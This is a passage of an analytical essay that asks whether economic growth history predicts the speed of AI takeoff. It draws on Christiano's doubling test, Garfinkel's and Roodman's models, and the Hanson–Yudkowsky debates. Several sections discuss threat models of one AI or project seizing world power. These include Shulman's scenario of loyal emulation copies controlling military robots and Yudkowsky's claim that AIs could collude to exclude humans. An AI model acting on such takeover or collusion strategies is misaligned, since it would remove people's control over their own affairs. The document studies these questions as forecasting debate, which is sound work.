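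Part of the break's size comes from the data switching countries in the same year. In US data alone, the yearly gain rose about three and a half times from the years before 1930 to 1950, compared with ninefold in the combined series. But the switch doesn't explain the whole break, since a formal test on the US series also finds one, in 1933.

The two earlier breaks have weaker support. Philippon had no direct measure of British productivity before 1890, so he derived one from income per person by assuming that hours worked and capital's share of income had not changed. He calls these "heroic assumptions". If people worked longer hours in the late seventeenth century, as some historians believe, part of the break in 1650 reflects the extra hours rather than higher productivity. In an earlier version, Philippon (2022) placed that break somewhere between 1650 and 1700.

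The newest version, *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026), tests whether productivity grows by equal yearly amounts or equal percentages in 23 countries, using US data from 1890 onwards. Equal amounts predicted productivity better in most of them, including the United States. When the paper allows two breaks in the US trend, it finds a clear one in the 1930s but cannot date the other with any confidence. The dates 1650 and 1830 appear only in the conclusion, which cites Philippon's 2022 paper. The tests make additive growth more credible for the twentieth century but add no evidence on when industrial growth began.

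### From a cotton mill to the world

A cotton-spinning workshop could change its methods within months. Crafts (2014), in *Industrialization*, cites an estimate that the spinning jenny, a machine that let one worker spin many threads at once, gave its English buyers a return of 38% a year in the 1770s. The whole cotton industry grew by about 7% a year between 1770 and 1815, doubling roughly every ten years. Measured by doubling time, as Hanson measures growth, that is faster than the world economy today.

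National output hardly changed at first. Cotton was about 6% of industry, and if industry was a third of the economy, cotton was 2% of national output. Growing at 7% a year, it would have added only 0.14 percentage points to national growth. Even at constant prices, cotton would have taken about twenty years at that rate to add nearly half a point to annual growth. In reality, cotton goods became much cheaper, which held back the industry's share of national output.

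Steam power took longer still. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but British industry relied more on water than on steam until about 1830, when the country's steam engines together supplied only around 165,000 horsepower. Early low-pressure engines burned a lot of coal. High-pressure engines, which used less and also suited railways and ships, came into general use only in the second half of the nineteenth century. Steam had its greatest effect on British productivity between 1850 and 1875, nearly a hundred years after Watt's patent.

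Economists estimate a technology's effect on growth through growth accounting, in which its contribution depends on how fast it improves and how much of the economy uses it. By this method, Crafts puts steam's contribution to TFP growth between 1760 and 1830 at 0.014 percentage points a year, or about 1% over the seventy years. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2004), an earlier study, also counted investment in the new machinery and still found a small, late effect. Yet in the same study, technological change as a whole accounts for all of the acceleration in output per worker. Most of that acceleration therefore came from technologies other than steam, and it did not come within a few years of steam's arrival.

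Much of the economy had little contact with the new machines. In 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed 13.4% of British workers, fewer than domestic service and distribution. National averages therefore hide rapid change in a few places. According to a retrospective review of *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959*, Deane and Cole suspected that studying the origins of growth through national totals could obscure what mattered most. But world growth forecasts predict a total, and a fast-growing sector has little effect on the total until it is large.

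The same arithmetic applies to countries. Britain's share of the world's industrial production rose from 1.9% in 1750 to 22.9% in 1880, while China's fell from 32.8% to 12.5%. British growth could not raise the world's growth rate much until Britain's share was large, and some British producers gained at the expense of Asian ones. In the United States, which overtook Britain, total factor productivity grew 0.4% a year from 1855 to 1890 and 1.3% a year from 1890 to 1905.

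World product grew by about 0.27% a year between 1500 and 1700 in DeLong's estimates, and by about 3.7% a year during the twentieth century. In Hanson's plain-sum model, it grew by 1.2% a year from 1730 to 1903. So the world reached its modern growth rate more than a century after the first cotton mills opened, but that rate was higher than Britain's even in its best period, 1950 to 1973, when British output grew by 3.4% a year.

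### What someone alive at the time could have noticed

Suppose a statistician in 1780 had known Britain's output every year and its exact trend. Growth then rose from 0.85% to 1.48% a year, so output would have risen about 0.6% further above the old trend each year. But in Crafts and Mills's model, output varies unpredictably by about 5.5% from year to year, partly because of harvests and wars and partly because of errors in the reconstructed figures. The gap would have taken about 17 years to exceed twice that amount. Even then, almost in 1800, the statistician could not have known whether the faster growth would last, since the previous spurt in income per person had faded in the early 1700s.

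Even in hindsight, and with six centuries of figures, economists place the main changes around 1600, 1663, 1781, 1822, 1830 or 1853, depending on whether they study productivity, income per person or total output, and on what they assume about the shape of the trend. Some of these dates can all be right because they refer to different measures, but none identifies a decade in which Britain became an industrial economy.

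The change was nevertheless large, and it lasted. British output would take about a century to double at the growth rate of 1700 to 1760, but about thirty years at the rate of 1856 to 1873. Output grew faster than it had before 1760 in every later peacetime period that Crafts lists, even the slow years from 2007 to 2016.

By Hanson's relative measure, the rise was clearly short for the world as a whole. Even if it lasted from the 1660s to 1903, it took only about a quarter of the 900 years the farming economy had needed to double. For Britain, the result depends on the starting date. British output had been doubling roughly every 116 years before 1781. A transition from 1780 to 1830 would have taken less than half that time, equivalent to six or seven years in an economy that doubles every 15 years. If the transition began in the 1660s, when income per person first started to grow, it took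 nearly one and a half doubling times, equivalent to 22 years in the same modern economy.

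## The same history read as continuous acceleration

Britain's growth rate rose in stages over more than a century, which fits poorly with the view that industrialisation was a switch from one steady rate to another. Some people conclude that there was no switch, and that growth has sped up unevenly for at least ten thousand years, with farming and industry being names for two of the faster stretches. Paul Christiano is the best-known defender of this reading in the debate about AI. He expects AI to make the economy grow extraordinarily fast, but only after slower stages that people will be able to see.

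### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano set out his position in *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on his blog from February 2018. He thought his main disagreement with people who expect a fast takeoff was about what happens before anyone builds a superintelligent machine. They expect weaker AI systems to matter little, and growth to jump from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Christiano thought somewhat weaker systems would already have transformed the economy by then. These systems might not double world output in a year, but they could raise growth to, say, 50%, and he expected them to arrive years, rather than months or decades, before systems that could double it.

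His main reason is investment. If a project can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much to train an AI that would only be extremely profitable. Developers want useful machines, so they will exploit each level of ability as they reach it. He also thought it was historically uncommon for a single missing insight to be the difference between a useless technology and an overwhelming one.

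To make the disagreement measurable, he proposed a doubling test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. He expected the same pattern at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. He chose output because he considered it a good indicator of other large effects, including military advantage.

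A "slow" takeoff in this sense is still very fast. Suppose output has been growing at 3% a year, then doubles over four years and doubles again in the fifth year. This is slow by Christiano's test, yet output has quadrupled in five years, which would take 47 years at 3% growth. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo remarks that even Christiano's continuous takeoff happens much faster than any mainstream view allows, so he doubts that settling the dispute would change much in AI safety work.

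In a later online discussion, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff by this test at about 30%, and the chance of the more extreme course that Yudkowsky expected at 10% to 20%. He first said he had set the threshold above any plausible historical precedent. Another participant replied that researchers had already found two precedents.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies a general form of the test to estimates of world product, mostly from DeLong. It counts a break when output doubles in some number of years without having already doubled in four times as many years or fewer. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BCE, though it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, apparently without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or fewer. The records before 10,000 BCE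 are sparse, but at the pace they indicate, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. The closest later case, the doubling in the three centuries after 1300, narrowly fails to qualify. AI Impacts found no such break at industrialisation.

Christiano agreed that he had been wrong about precedent. He now described a fast takeoff as probably similar to the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times. At that speed, the doubling between 10,000 and 4000 BCE would take about seven months. But he distrusted the figures and suspected that revisions would keep making these early accelerations look less abrupt.

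The radiocarbon evidence gives him some support. If populations were already doubling every 1,700 years or so after the Ice Age, the doubling after 4000 BCE followed earlier ones that took well under the four-thousand-year limit, so it no longer counts as a break. There might still have been an earlier break, when foragers first began to multiply at that rate. By Christiano's test, then, the Industrial Revolution is a precedent for a slow takeoff, and farming is at most a doubtful precedent for a fast one.

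### One accelerating process or several

Ben Garfinkel's review, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, distinguishes two explanations of why growth is faster now than it was in antiquity. The first is stable dynamics, meaning that one process operated throughout and kept accelerating. The second is a phase transition that changed the process itself, in which case growth before the change provides little evidence about growth after it.

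The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for the stable version. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. In its simplest form, this feedback makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy:

growth rate = *s* × output^*B*

If *B* is 0, growth is exponential, at the constant rate *s*. If *B* is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, which is called hyperbolic growth. With hyperbolic growth starting at 3% a year, the rate reaches 6% once output has doubled and 12% once it has doubled again. The first five doublings take about 17, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years. In the equation, output becomes infinite after 33 years. Nobody in this debate expects that to happen, but many expect the pattern to continue until physical limits stop it. An economy on this path passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff because each doubling takes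 half as long as the one before.

Garfinkel doubts that a single equation can describe ten thousand years of growth. Foragers moved too often to accumulate much equipment, and he suspects that human evolution and changes in climate drove most of their population growth. Farmers could clear land, breed animals and pass both on. Before industrialisation, nearly all economies depended on plants for energy, most people were poor and uneducated, and organised research contributed almost nothing. He finds it easy to believe that changes this large raised how fast an economy could grow.

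He also points out that growth rates in modern countries differ enormously for reasons that have little to do with population, and that some countries have grown much faster after removing an obstacle such as bad political institutions. Premodern states may have resembled today's worst-performing economies and faced further obstacles, such as a lack of fossil fuels and artificial fertiliser.

Garfinkel cites the economic historian Robert Allen for an example of how several changes might have triggered one another. In Allen's account, expanding trade made English wages unusually high, while coal was unusually cheap. Machines that saved labour by burning coal were therefore worth inventing in England, though they would have lost money elsewhere. The profits financed more invention, and growth that had depended on trade began to depend on technology.

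Historians disagree on many points, and Garfinkel considers the phase transition at least about as plausible as noisy hyperbolic growth, but not clearly more plausible. If growth was not hyperbolic, he thinks the most likely alternative is less regular than Hanson's steady growth modes. Growth within each era may have followed no simple pattern, under a rough ceiling that rose from one era to the next.

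### Noise, parameters and the centuries between the revolutions

Christiano replied in the comments on Garfinkel's review. He accepted that farming could have caused a real break, because if total food is what people find plus what they grow, and only the amount they grow is increasing, growth speeds up once that amount is large. He saw no comparable reason for a break at industrialisation. He thought Garfinkel's long list of differences made a break less likely, because many separate causes would tend to change at different times and produce a gradual acceleration. Garfinkel responded that the causes were probably connected, and that historians commonly believe they did change within the same few centuries, even if nobody can fully explain why.

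Christiano and Garfinkel also disagreed about how to weigh a simple model against a complicated one. A model with three eras needs a growth rate for each, plus the dates and sharpness of the transitions. With so many adjustable parameters, some version is bound to fit well, so Christiano argued that any particular version deserves less initial trust than a model with few parameters. Garfinkel thought that what historians know about the eras counts for at least as much as simplicity.

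Growth between the agricultural and industrial revolutions could in principle settle the matter, since steady growth would favor a phase transition and accelerating growth would favor stable dynamics. Christiano started from a rough figure of five-fold growth between AD 1 and 1700. At that rate, the economy would have grown 13,000-fold in the ten thousand years before AD 1. Common estimates imply less than a hundredfold, so growth must have sped up well before industrialization.

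This depends heavily on the figure for AD 1. As Christiano noted, if the economy only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold, which is close to the estimates. Garfinkel fitted the equation above to population figures up to 1700 and got a plausible range for *B* of about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for steady exponential growth. Christiano objected that the method was too sensitive to noise, and Garfinkel agreed that his result did not matter much with data this bad. The centuries after 1500 do not help either. Maize and potatoes from the Americas raised populations across the Old World, a one-off event that could hide any underlying trend, and even in the 1970s, estimates of China's then-current population differed by up to 15%.

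David Roodman added that the argument does not need a *B* as high as 1, because growth accelerates for any value above zero. He also tested whether industrialisation was surprising for an economy on a single accelerating path. His model, in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), makes growth depend on the size of the economy and adds random shocks whose effects carry forward, as when an epidemic delays an invention and everything that would have followed from it. When he fitted the model to world product since 10,000 BCE, most observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions.

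The model's errors follow a pattern, however. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 is progressively further above what the model predicts, and from 1960 onwards it falls steadily lower relative to the predictions. Output in the first century of industrialisation is still higher than expected when Roodman fits the model only to the data before each date. In his comments on Garfinkel's review, he wrote that a version fitted to data up to 1700 put the chance of output as high as it was in 1820 at about one in ten.

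A run of high results followed by a run of low ones is stronger evidence against continuous acceleration than a single one-in-ten result would be, and Roodman himself became open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes. Christiano argues that such runs could occur even if the underlying process never changed. Good institutions or a productive area of technology can favour growth for several generations, so growth in neighbouring periods would tend to differ from the model's predictions in the same direction.

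### What Erdil infers from the growth modes

Ege Erdil, in *Phase Transitions and AGI*, takes the eras in Hanson's model as real phases and asks how long the present one will last. Hanson's figures give 8.9 doublings of world product for foraging and 7.5 for farming, and Erdil counts about ten so far for industry. He assumes that each phase has the same unknown chance of ending during any doubling, and starts with no opinion about what that chance is. Adding up the doublings seen so far gives 26.4, and the probability that the industrial phase lasts at least *t* more doublings works out as

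(26.4 / (26.4 + *t*))²

For two doublings, this gives an 86% chance of no transition and a 14% chance of one. Two doublings take about 40 years if the doubling time is about 20 years. Erdil calculates that reaching even odds would require evidence about six times as likely if the transition is that close as if it is not. When he wrote, he did not think AI had provided such evidence. Hanson had used nearly the same counts to suggest that a transition was overdue. Two completed phases are too few to decide between Hanson's view and Erdil's, and Erdil's percentages change considerably if he allows for extremely long phases.

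In the comments, Christiano questioned whether the phases exist. He thought the eight parameters in Hanson's smoother formula were enough to fit most irregularities in the data. He suggested drawing ten random histories from a model like Roodman's, in which growth accelerates continuously, and fitting Hanson's curves to them. He expected the results to look about as much like a series of separate modes as real history does.

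He also pressed Erdil on Britain. Hanson's formula implies that the industrial mode grows at about 12% a year, yet Britain grew at less than 1% when it supposedly entered that mode. British output had already been growing far faster than a typical farming society's since the late fifteenth century, so he asked whether the transition had happened by 1476. Erdil placed it between the early seventeenth century and the end of the Napoleonic Wars, but conceded that these figures favoured a smoother model and that the picture was less clear than he had believed.

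Erdil's best counterargument is that income per person in Britain and the United States has grown at a nearly constant rate for two centuries, which is strange if growth accelerates with the size of the economy. Christiano replied that British income per person roughly doubled in the nineteenth century and grew five-fold in the twentieth, so the growth rate did rise. But he acknowledged that the rate only doubled, whereas a hyperbolic model would have predicted a four-fold rise, and that such models also fail to predict the slowdown since about 1960.

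He proposed a contest in which each side would write down a complete model, fit it to the data up to some year, and predict the following century. He expected the accelerating model to win. Erdil thought it might, but said he still would not trust it on the one question that mattered to him, whether a sharp acceleration was near. Neither ran the contest in that discussion.

### Steam engines and nuclear weapons

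According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, Christiano and Yudkowsky met on a Discord server on 14 September 2021 to work out why they disagreed about takeoff. Yudkowsky had written a running commentary on *Takeoff Speeds*, and he objected most strongly to the idea that a machine with 95% of the necessary technology would have close to 95% of the impact. He asked for an example of a cryptocurrency that had most of Bitcoin's ideas a year before Bitcoin and did a tenth of its business.

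Christiano accepted that inventions sometimes appear suddenly, but thought that those that do are nearly always small at first. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was barely useful. Before flight could matter to the economy, it had to become an industry in which many firms made improvements, and by then progress was fairly predictable. He expected AI to resemble computers, cars, trains and factories, and regarded nuclear weapons as the most extreme plausible comparison. Even the atomic bomb took years and the equivalent of tens of billions of dollars to develop, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending.

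Yudkowsky answered that people who like smooth graphs can always find industries that have them. He argued that world output grows smoothly because it adds up a vast number of things and because every production process has several bottlenecks, so improving one step barely raises the total. He therefore expected output to stay close to its old trend until an AI could bypass the human economy altogether, in which case steady growth would not be a sign of safety.

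One reader of the exchange suggested that Yudkowsky thinks of advanced AI as a locomotive with a missing part. People can push it at walking pace, but once someone fits the part, it accelerates to full speed without ever settling at 20 kilometres an hour. Another reader replied that real steam engines developed gradually. Thomas Savery's and Thomas Newcomen's early engines pumped water inefficiently, James Watt made them far more efficient, and only later could an engine move its own weight along a track. A defender of Yudkowsky's view accepted that first versions are always poor compared with later ones, but pointed out that the first atomic bombs were crude too, and each destroyed a city.

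The history of the steam engine is good evidence for Christiano's claim that important machines usually have weaker predecessors, but it gives less support to using economic output to track their progress. Engines improved for more than a century before they had much effect on British productivity, so anyone watching only the growth figures would have missed nearly all of that improvement.

### When power shifts before output does

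Daniel Kokotajlo makes this objection in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He cares about the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to change how AI turns out. It could come well before or well after growth accelerates, and he thinks before is more likely. If so, Christiano's test, which is based on growth, doesn't measure when that point arrives.

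His historical example is European expansion before 1700. By then, Spain had conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, and European states had colonies or trading posts on every inhabited continent except Australia, though world product was still growing slowly. In Mexico and Peru, power decisively changed hands more than two centuries before the economic acceleration that historians associate with industry.

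The example shows that conquest does not require rapid growth in world output. Growth may still have changed, since the world economy probably grew much more between 1500 and 1800 than in the previous three centuries, partly because of the same voyages. One participant in the post's comments decided that the Industrial Revolution supported part of the argument less well than they had thought.

Total output can also lag because a fast-growing sector adds little to it while the sector is small, as cotton did in Britain's national figures. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* applies this reasoning to AI, which could dominate the economy soon after its effect on total output becomes visible. Christiano described a similar case, in which an automated sector doubles every one or two years and adds about five percentage points to world growth by the time it makes up a tenth of the economy. He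 still thought this was unlikely to produce a fast takeoff by his test.

A simple calculation supports him for a sector growing at that speed. Suppose the rest of the economy grows at 3% a year and total output is the sum of the two parts. If the AI sector triples every year, total output grows 2.2-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff is slow. If the sector quadruples every year, output grows only 1.7-fold in those four years, and the takeoff is fast. The dividing line is a doubling time of about seven months, however small the sector was at the start. If AI also makes the rest of the economy more productive, output rises earlier and a slow takeoff becomes more likely. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* says the conclusion depends on this benefit, and expects it to be small because the parts of production that AI cannot speed up would limit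 production as a whole.

### How much warning each reading implies

The two readings differ more about the path of growth than about where it ends up. Hanson's modes lead to an economy that doubles in weeks. Continuous acceleration has no stopping point short of physical limits, and some of its defenders think growth above 1,000% a year is possible. Christiano told Garfinkel that his forecast would hardly change even if he lost every point in their argument. He concluded from history alone only that another acceleration may or may not come soon, which was enough to make him look at what was happening in AI itself.

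The readings imply different amounts of warning. In the hyperbolic example, growth takes about 15 years to go from 6% a year to the start of the first one-year doubling, passing through every rate in between. Erdil estimates that if growth moves in phases, signs of a transition appear less than half a doubling time ahead, which today means less than a decade. A transition as abrupt as the one to farming in Hanson's figures would take only months.

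How much warning people get affects which preparations they can safely postpone. If takeoff is continuous, Christiano expects that researchers can test safety methods on weaker systems and that governments can see what is coming and respond. If it is not, they would have to finish much of that work while the economy still looked normal. They would also have to recognise the signs in time, and Alexander points out in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that progress can look gradual only in retrospect. The clearest sign in Christiano's test is a completed four-year doubling, and on the hyperbolic path the first one-year doubling would begin two years later.

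## Fast growth without a single winner: Hanson's position in 2008

An economy can speed up abruptly without anyone taking control of it, and power can change hands while growth stays slow, as it did when Spain conquered Mexico and Peru. People who talk about a "fast takeoff" often confuse the two, which has made Hanson's view hard to classify. Econlib (2013) said he expected superintelligence to arrive in "a gradual and decentralized manner", though three years earlier the same site had called the transition he expected sudden. "Decentralized" is right, but "gradual" fits poorly with the forecast in *Outside View of Singularity* that the world economy would soon double every week to month.

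In November 2008, Hanson put the odds that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful below 1%, and said Yudkowsky put them over 10%. Both figures applied only to this concentration of power in one AI. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was giving him too much credit, because I. J. Good had thought of the intelligence explosion first, but he neither confirmed nor corrected the 10% figure. Kaj Sotala later presented that figure as Yudkowsky's own estimate in a summary of the debate.

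Speed still affects concentration, because a slower rise gives others time to react. Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if foom took two years instead of a week. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but not unheard of.

### Why first movers have gained less each time

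Hanson's case against a single winner rests on who gained from earlier transitions. The first successful form of life left no trace of any rival, and humans got far ahead of chimpanzees, but the first farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads. He attributes the difference mainly to how easily innovations leaked to others. Early humans could not pass a useful change in the brain to chimpanzees, so it spread only as humans multiplied and displaced other animals. In contrast, neighbours could copy a farmer's crops, and foreign manufacturers could copy machines.

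*Outside View of Singularity* adds two more reasons, one of which is interdependence. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, whose economies were closely tied to its own. Western Europe as a whole gained much more on outsiders. Hanson argued that as larger parts of the world come to depend on one another, a small group finds it harder to displace everyone else.

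The other reason is that each doubling of the economy now spans fewer human generations. Assuming 25-year generations, the economy took about 10,000 generations to double in the foraging era and 36 in the farming era, and it takes less than one today. If a pioneer's lead lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling, later pioneers' descendants have fewer generations to outgrow everyone else. Hanson admitted that this part of the argument was sensitive to generation time. Machines could reverse the trend. If a machine could copy itself in a day, a month-long doubling would contain thirty generations.

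In *Friendliness Factors*, one of the posts that opened the debate, Hanson asked what determines how far the best of several competing firms beats the rest at making a product such as a lawnmower or mobile phone. Leaks of information between firms narrow the gap, and shared standards help competitors understand and use what leaks. The gap widens if past wins make it easier to win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices instead of many small ones. Yudkowsky agreed with all of Hanson's factors, though he thought "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been a clearer title. He proposed adding "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement, which he thought explained much of the human lead over other animals. Hanson was not sure he understood the idea.

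The historical record supports Hanson on the gap between a leader and its closest rivals, since no single village or firm won. It is less reassuring for those further behind. Farmers almost entirely replaced the foragers of Denmark and Britain, and China lost more than half of its share of world industry.

Yudkowsky argued that AIs could leave humans behind even if they traded improvements with one another. People could not install a better algorithm in their own brains, so a barrier like the one between chimpanzees and humans would separate humans from AIs. Hanson's reply relied on institutions rather than leaks of innovations. He wrote that AIs would need property rights and law to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would put those institutions at risk. Yudkowsky thought AIs could easily agree among themselves to leave humans out.

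### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson tested the idea of a runaway leader by inventing a company, UberTool, and asking readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists considering its business plan. UberTool has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to spend millions on repeated rounds of improvement, selling a few minor patents but keeping the main advances to itself, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. The potential gain is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify investing. Hanson asked what could convince anyone that the chance was even that high. Yudkowsky replied that the company would need an innovation clearly bigger than farming, and that he would distrust founders who still talked about return on investment.

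The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, an American computing pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build still better tools, and he then led a team that did this for years. In 1968 he showed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse they had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team broke up. His ideas spread through the whole industry, but the team never pulled ahead, and its tools do not seem to have made it unusually productive, even at improving those tools.

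Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he could have travelled through time to see modern software. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come gradually from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's team had failed because too little of what it made helped it make more.

Engelbart's experience is good evidence that seeing the right idea early is not enough to dominate an industry. It is weaker evidence about a team that hides its progress, because Engelbart demonstrated his inventions in public and, as Hanson acknowledged, never suggested that his team might take over the world. Yudkowsky also expected AI projects with conflicting values to share less than Engelbart had shared with fellow scientists.

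### A competitive economy of copied brains

In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson described how AI might arrive without a single winner. He expected the first human-level AI to be emulations, which are computer copies of scanned brains. Exclusive rights to an emulation that cost less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail within a decade, and others would learn from their mistakes. When one succeeded, investors would pour money into its rivals. Hanson could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead.

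Hanson thought the first emulation would probably be too expensive to employ, so the teams would compete to make theirs cheaper, mostly through many small improvements. A team would start selling emulations once they cost substantially less than workers in some profession. Selling might help competitors copy the design, but he thought teams would find the revenue irresistible. Regulators and customers might still take months or years to accept the product. The first team to emulate a brain might not be the first to sell emulations, and a third team might be the first to make them really cheap.

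Besides being quick to manufacture, emulations could run faster than human brains and help design better computer chips, which would speed up growth further. Hanson expected the economy to settle at a new, faster growth rate, as it had after earlier transitions, because people would make the easy improvements first and be left with the hard ones. The leading firm might earn trillions, and a leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. But he did not see how anyone could take over without a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

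A one-year lead is short today, but it could matter much more if growth sped up and leads didn't shrink. If the leader's output doubled every month and the runner-up started a year later, the leader would be 12 doublings ahead, or about 4,000 times as large. In Hanson's plain-sum model, world output took about 58 years to double in the nineteenth century, so even a fifty-year lead then amounted to less than one doubling. Hanson's conclusion therefore requires leads to shrink roughly in proportion to the doubling time. *Outside View of Singularity* considers what would follow if they did, but gives no evidence that they would.

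Yudkowsky raised a similar problem, noting that if emulations ran 10,000 times as fast as human brains, a fifty-minute head start would give them about a year to think. He accepted that a world in which everyone traded improvements might stay balanced, but he expected it to be much less stable than the present one.

### Could millions of copies act as one group?

Innovations leak partly because employees change jobs, quarrel and have divided loyalties. Carl Shulman argued that emulations could remove this source of leaks. A project could scan a few skilled people who shared an ideology and copy them until it had millions of workers with the same aims at the start. It could test the loyalty of some copies in ways that destroyed them, and restore others from saved versions if their values drifted. In the most extreme version of his scenario, a government gives these workers the country's server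 farms, puts them in control of military robots and extends its power over the rest of the world.

In a guest post, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman also explained why a project might prefer to keep its emulations to itself. Suppose they do research on how to make emulations run more efficiently. If *s* is the research done so far, *h* the available hardware and *e* the number of researchers that each unit of hardware can run, then

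rate of increase of *s* = *h* × *e*

and *e* rises as *s* does. If *e* is proportional to *s*, knowledge grows exponentially, and ten times as much hardware makes it double in a tenth of the time. A project that alone knew how to make cheap emulations could therefore turn money into further progress much more efficiently than its rivals.

Hanson called this a "basic economic confusion". An owner who uses emulations for research gives up the rent that others would have paid for them, so their labour is no cheaper for the owner than for a customer. He added that if firms gained a big advantage by supplying themselves, large conglomerates would usually beat specialised companies, and they do not. This is a good answer once emulations are for rent, but rivals cannot hire them while the design is secret. Shulman expected a firm to earn more by extending its monopoly than by selling early, and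 he thought it absurd to expect governments to leave such a firm in private hands.

Hanson did not believe that the copies would stay united. He thought firms would select people for scanning based on their sanity and earning power, not extreme loyalty, and he pointed out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He conceded that one could imagine "an economically powerful Stalin" running such a project.

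Shulman then used Hanson's own scenario to argue against him. Hanson expected most emulations to earn barely enough to rent the hardware they ran on. Suppose millions of copies of a programmer named Alice work in one of Google's server farms, and a new programming language makes their skills obsolete. Their owner replaces them with copies of Bob, who knows the new language, and the Alices cease to exist. Shulman argued that if the Alices would resist, the human owners of capital were likely to lose their property, and that if owners could make them submit, someone could use the same control to build an army of emulations and take over the world.

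Hanson replied that people in many poor societies had accepted early death and vast inequality, and that most of those societies were not totalitarian. He said owners could also prevent revolts by more ordinary means, such as tracking and disabling hardware due for repossession, introducing new versions slowly, or training copies of the same person for several jobs so that some would survive when one skill became obsolete. When Shulman asked how likely a secret government project with a six-month lead was to take over the world by such methods, Hanson gave no number. He answered that employers already check work histories and lenders already repossess cars, and that neither practice was remotely enough for a totalitarian world regime.

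Hanson made his most important concession a few days later, in *Total Tech Wars*. If researchers learned to scan and model brains while computers were still expensive, emulations would replace human workers gradually as computing costs fell. But if the last breakthrough in modelling came when computers were already cheap, one group could suddenly gain enormous wealth. A group that believed it was in a total war might turn that wealth into overwhelming military power. Hanson thought the belief in total war could be self-fulfilling and urged people not to encourage it.

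Shulman's objection is the strongest challenge to the historical argument because it concerns why knowledge leaked in the past. No farmer or factory owner could make a million copies of a loyal employee, so the earlier transitions provide little evidence about how long a workforce of such copies would keep a secret or stay united.

### Later versions of Hanson's view

By December 2008 Hanson had concluded that the "real sticking point" between him and Yudkowsky was whether growth would be local to one project. He could imagine the whole AI sector growing very quickly. But if developers used common standards and AIs improved mostly by accumulating knowledge that others could share, he did not see how one project could get far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky thought AIs would be built too differently to exchange much of what they learned. Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin in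 many incompatible forms and then converge, and that those who stick with unusual designs are marginalized.

Hanson thought a single winner would need a long series of powerful insights into how to design a mind. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, which he considered nowhere near enough. He reasoned that taking over a world of roughly ten billion people would require about ten billion times one person's capacity, or 33 doublings even for an AI that started at human level.

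Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question again in 2011, and Hanson wrote that year that he still thought it quite unlikely that one team's AI would go from tiny to world-dominating within a few weeks. He now put more weight on his doubt that there were design insights that would allow this, but he kept his argument about leaks. He noted that latecomers to farming and industry had still made big gains, while chimpanzees could not copy humans well enough to benefit. In 2013 he wrote that gains had been spread more equally with each of the last three transitions, though he called this history a useful but weak guide. In 2016 he sought funding from Open Philanthropy for three years of work on futures in which no single actor dominates AI.

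Hanson later became more doubtful that AI would arrive soon. In 2008 he had guessed that emulations were two to six decades away, but in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* he put human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several. In the same conversation, he argued that progress was unlikely to be "lumpy" enough for AI to arrive without much warning, since most innovation consists of many small steps. In *Foom update*, Hanson (2022) observed that people have usually waited for concrete examples of a technology before working out how to control it. He wrote that someone in the year 1000 could have done little useful thinking about how to control cars.

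Hanson also broadened his account of what would cause the next acceleration. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, the cause is any machine that can replace almost all human workers, whether or not it is a copied brain. He argued that factories can already double their physical capital in weeks or months, so the slow supply of workers limits growth. He treated an intelligence explosion as only one of thousands of imaginable feedback loops, and thought it would come after this acceleration if it required machines at least as smart as humans.

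Hanson's doubts about a single winner do not imply that humans will stay in charge. According to Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson rejects Yudkowsky's foom but still expects artificial life to prevail in the end.

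## Whether growth curves are too coarse to predict self-improving AI

Hanson argued from past growth that the economy would speed up enormously and that no single project would win. Yudkowsky thought growth data were too coarse to settle either question for a machine that can redesign itself. World product adds up everything people make, and a forecast based on its growth rate leaves out how anyone comes up with better designs. Yudkowsky made this objection in blog posts in 2008 and developed it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* in 2013. Hanson answered some parts of it better than others.

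### Where outside views work

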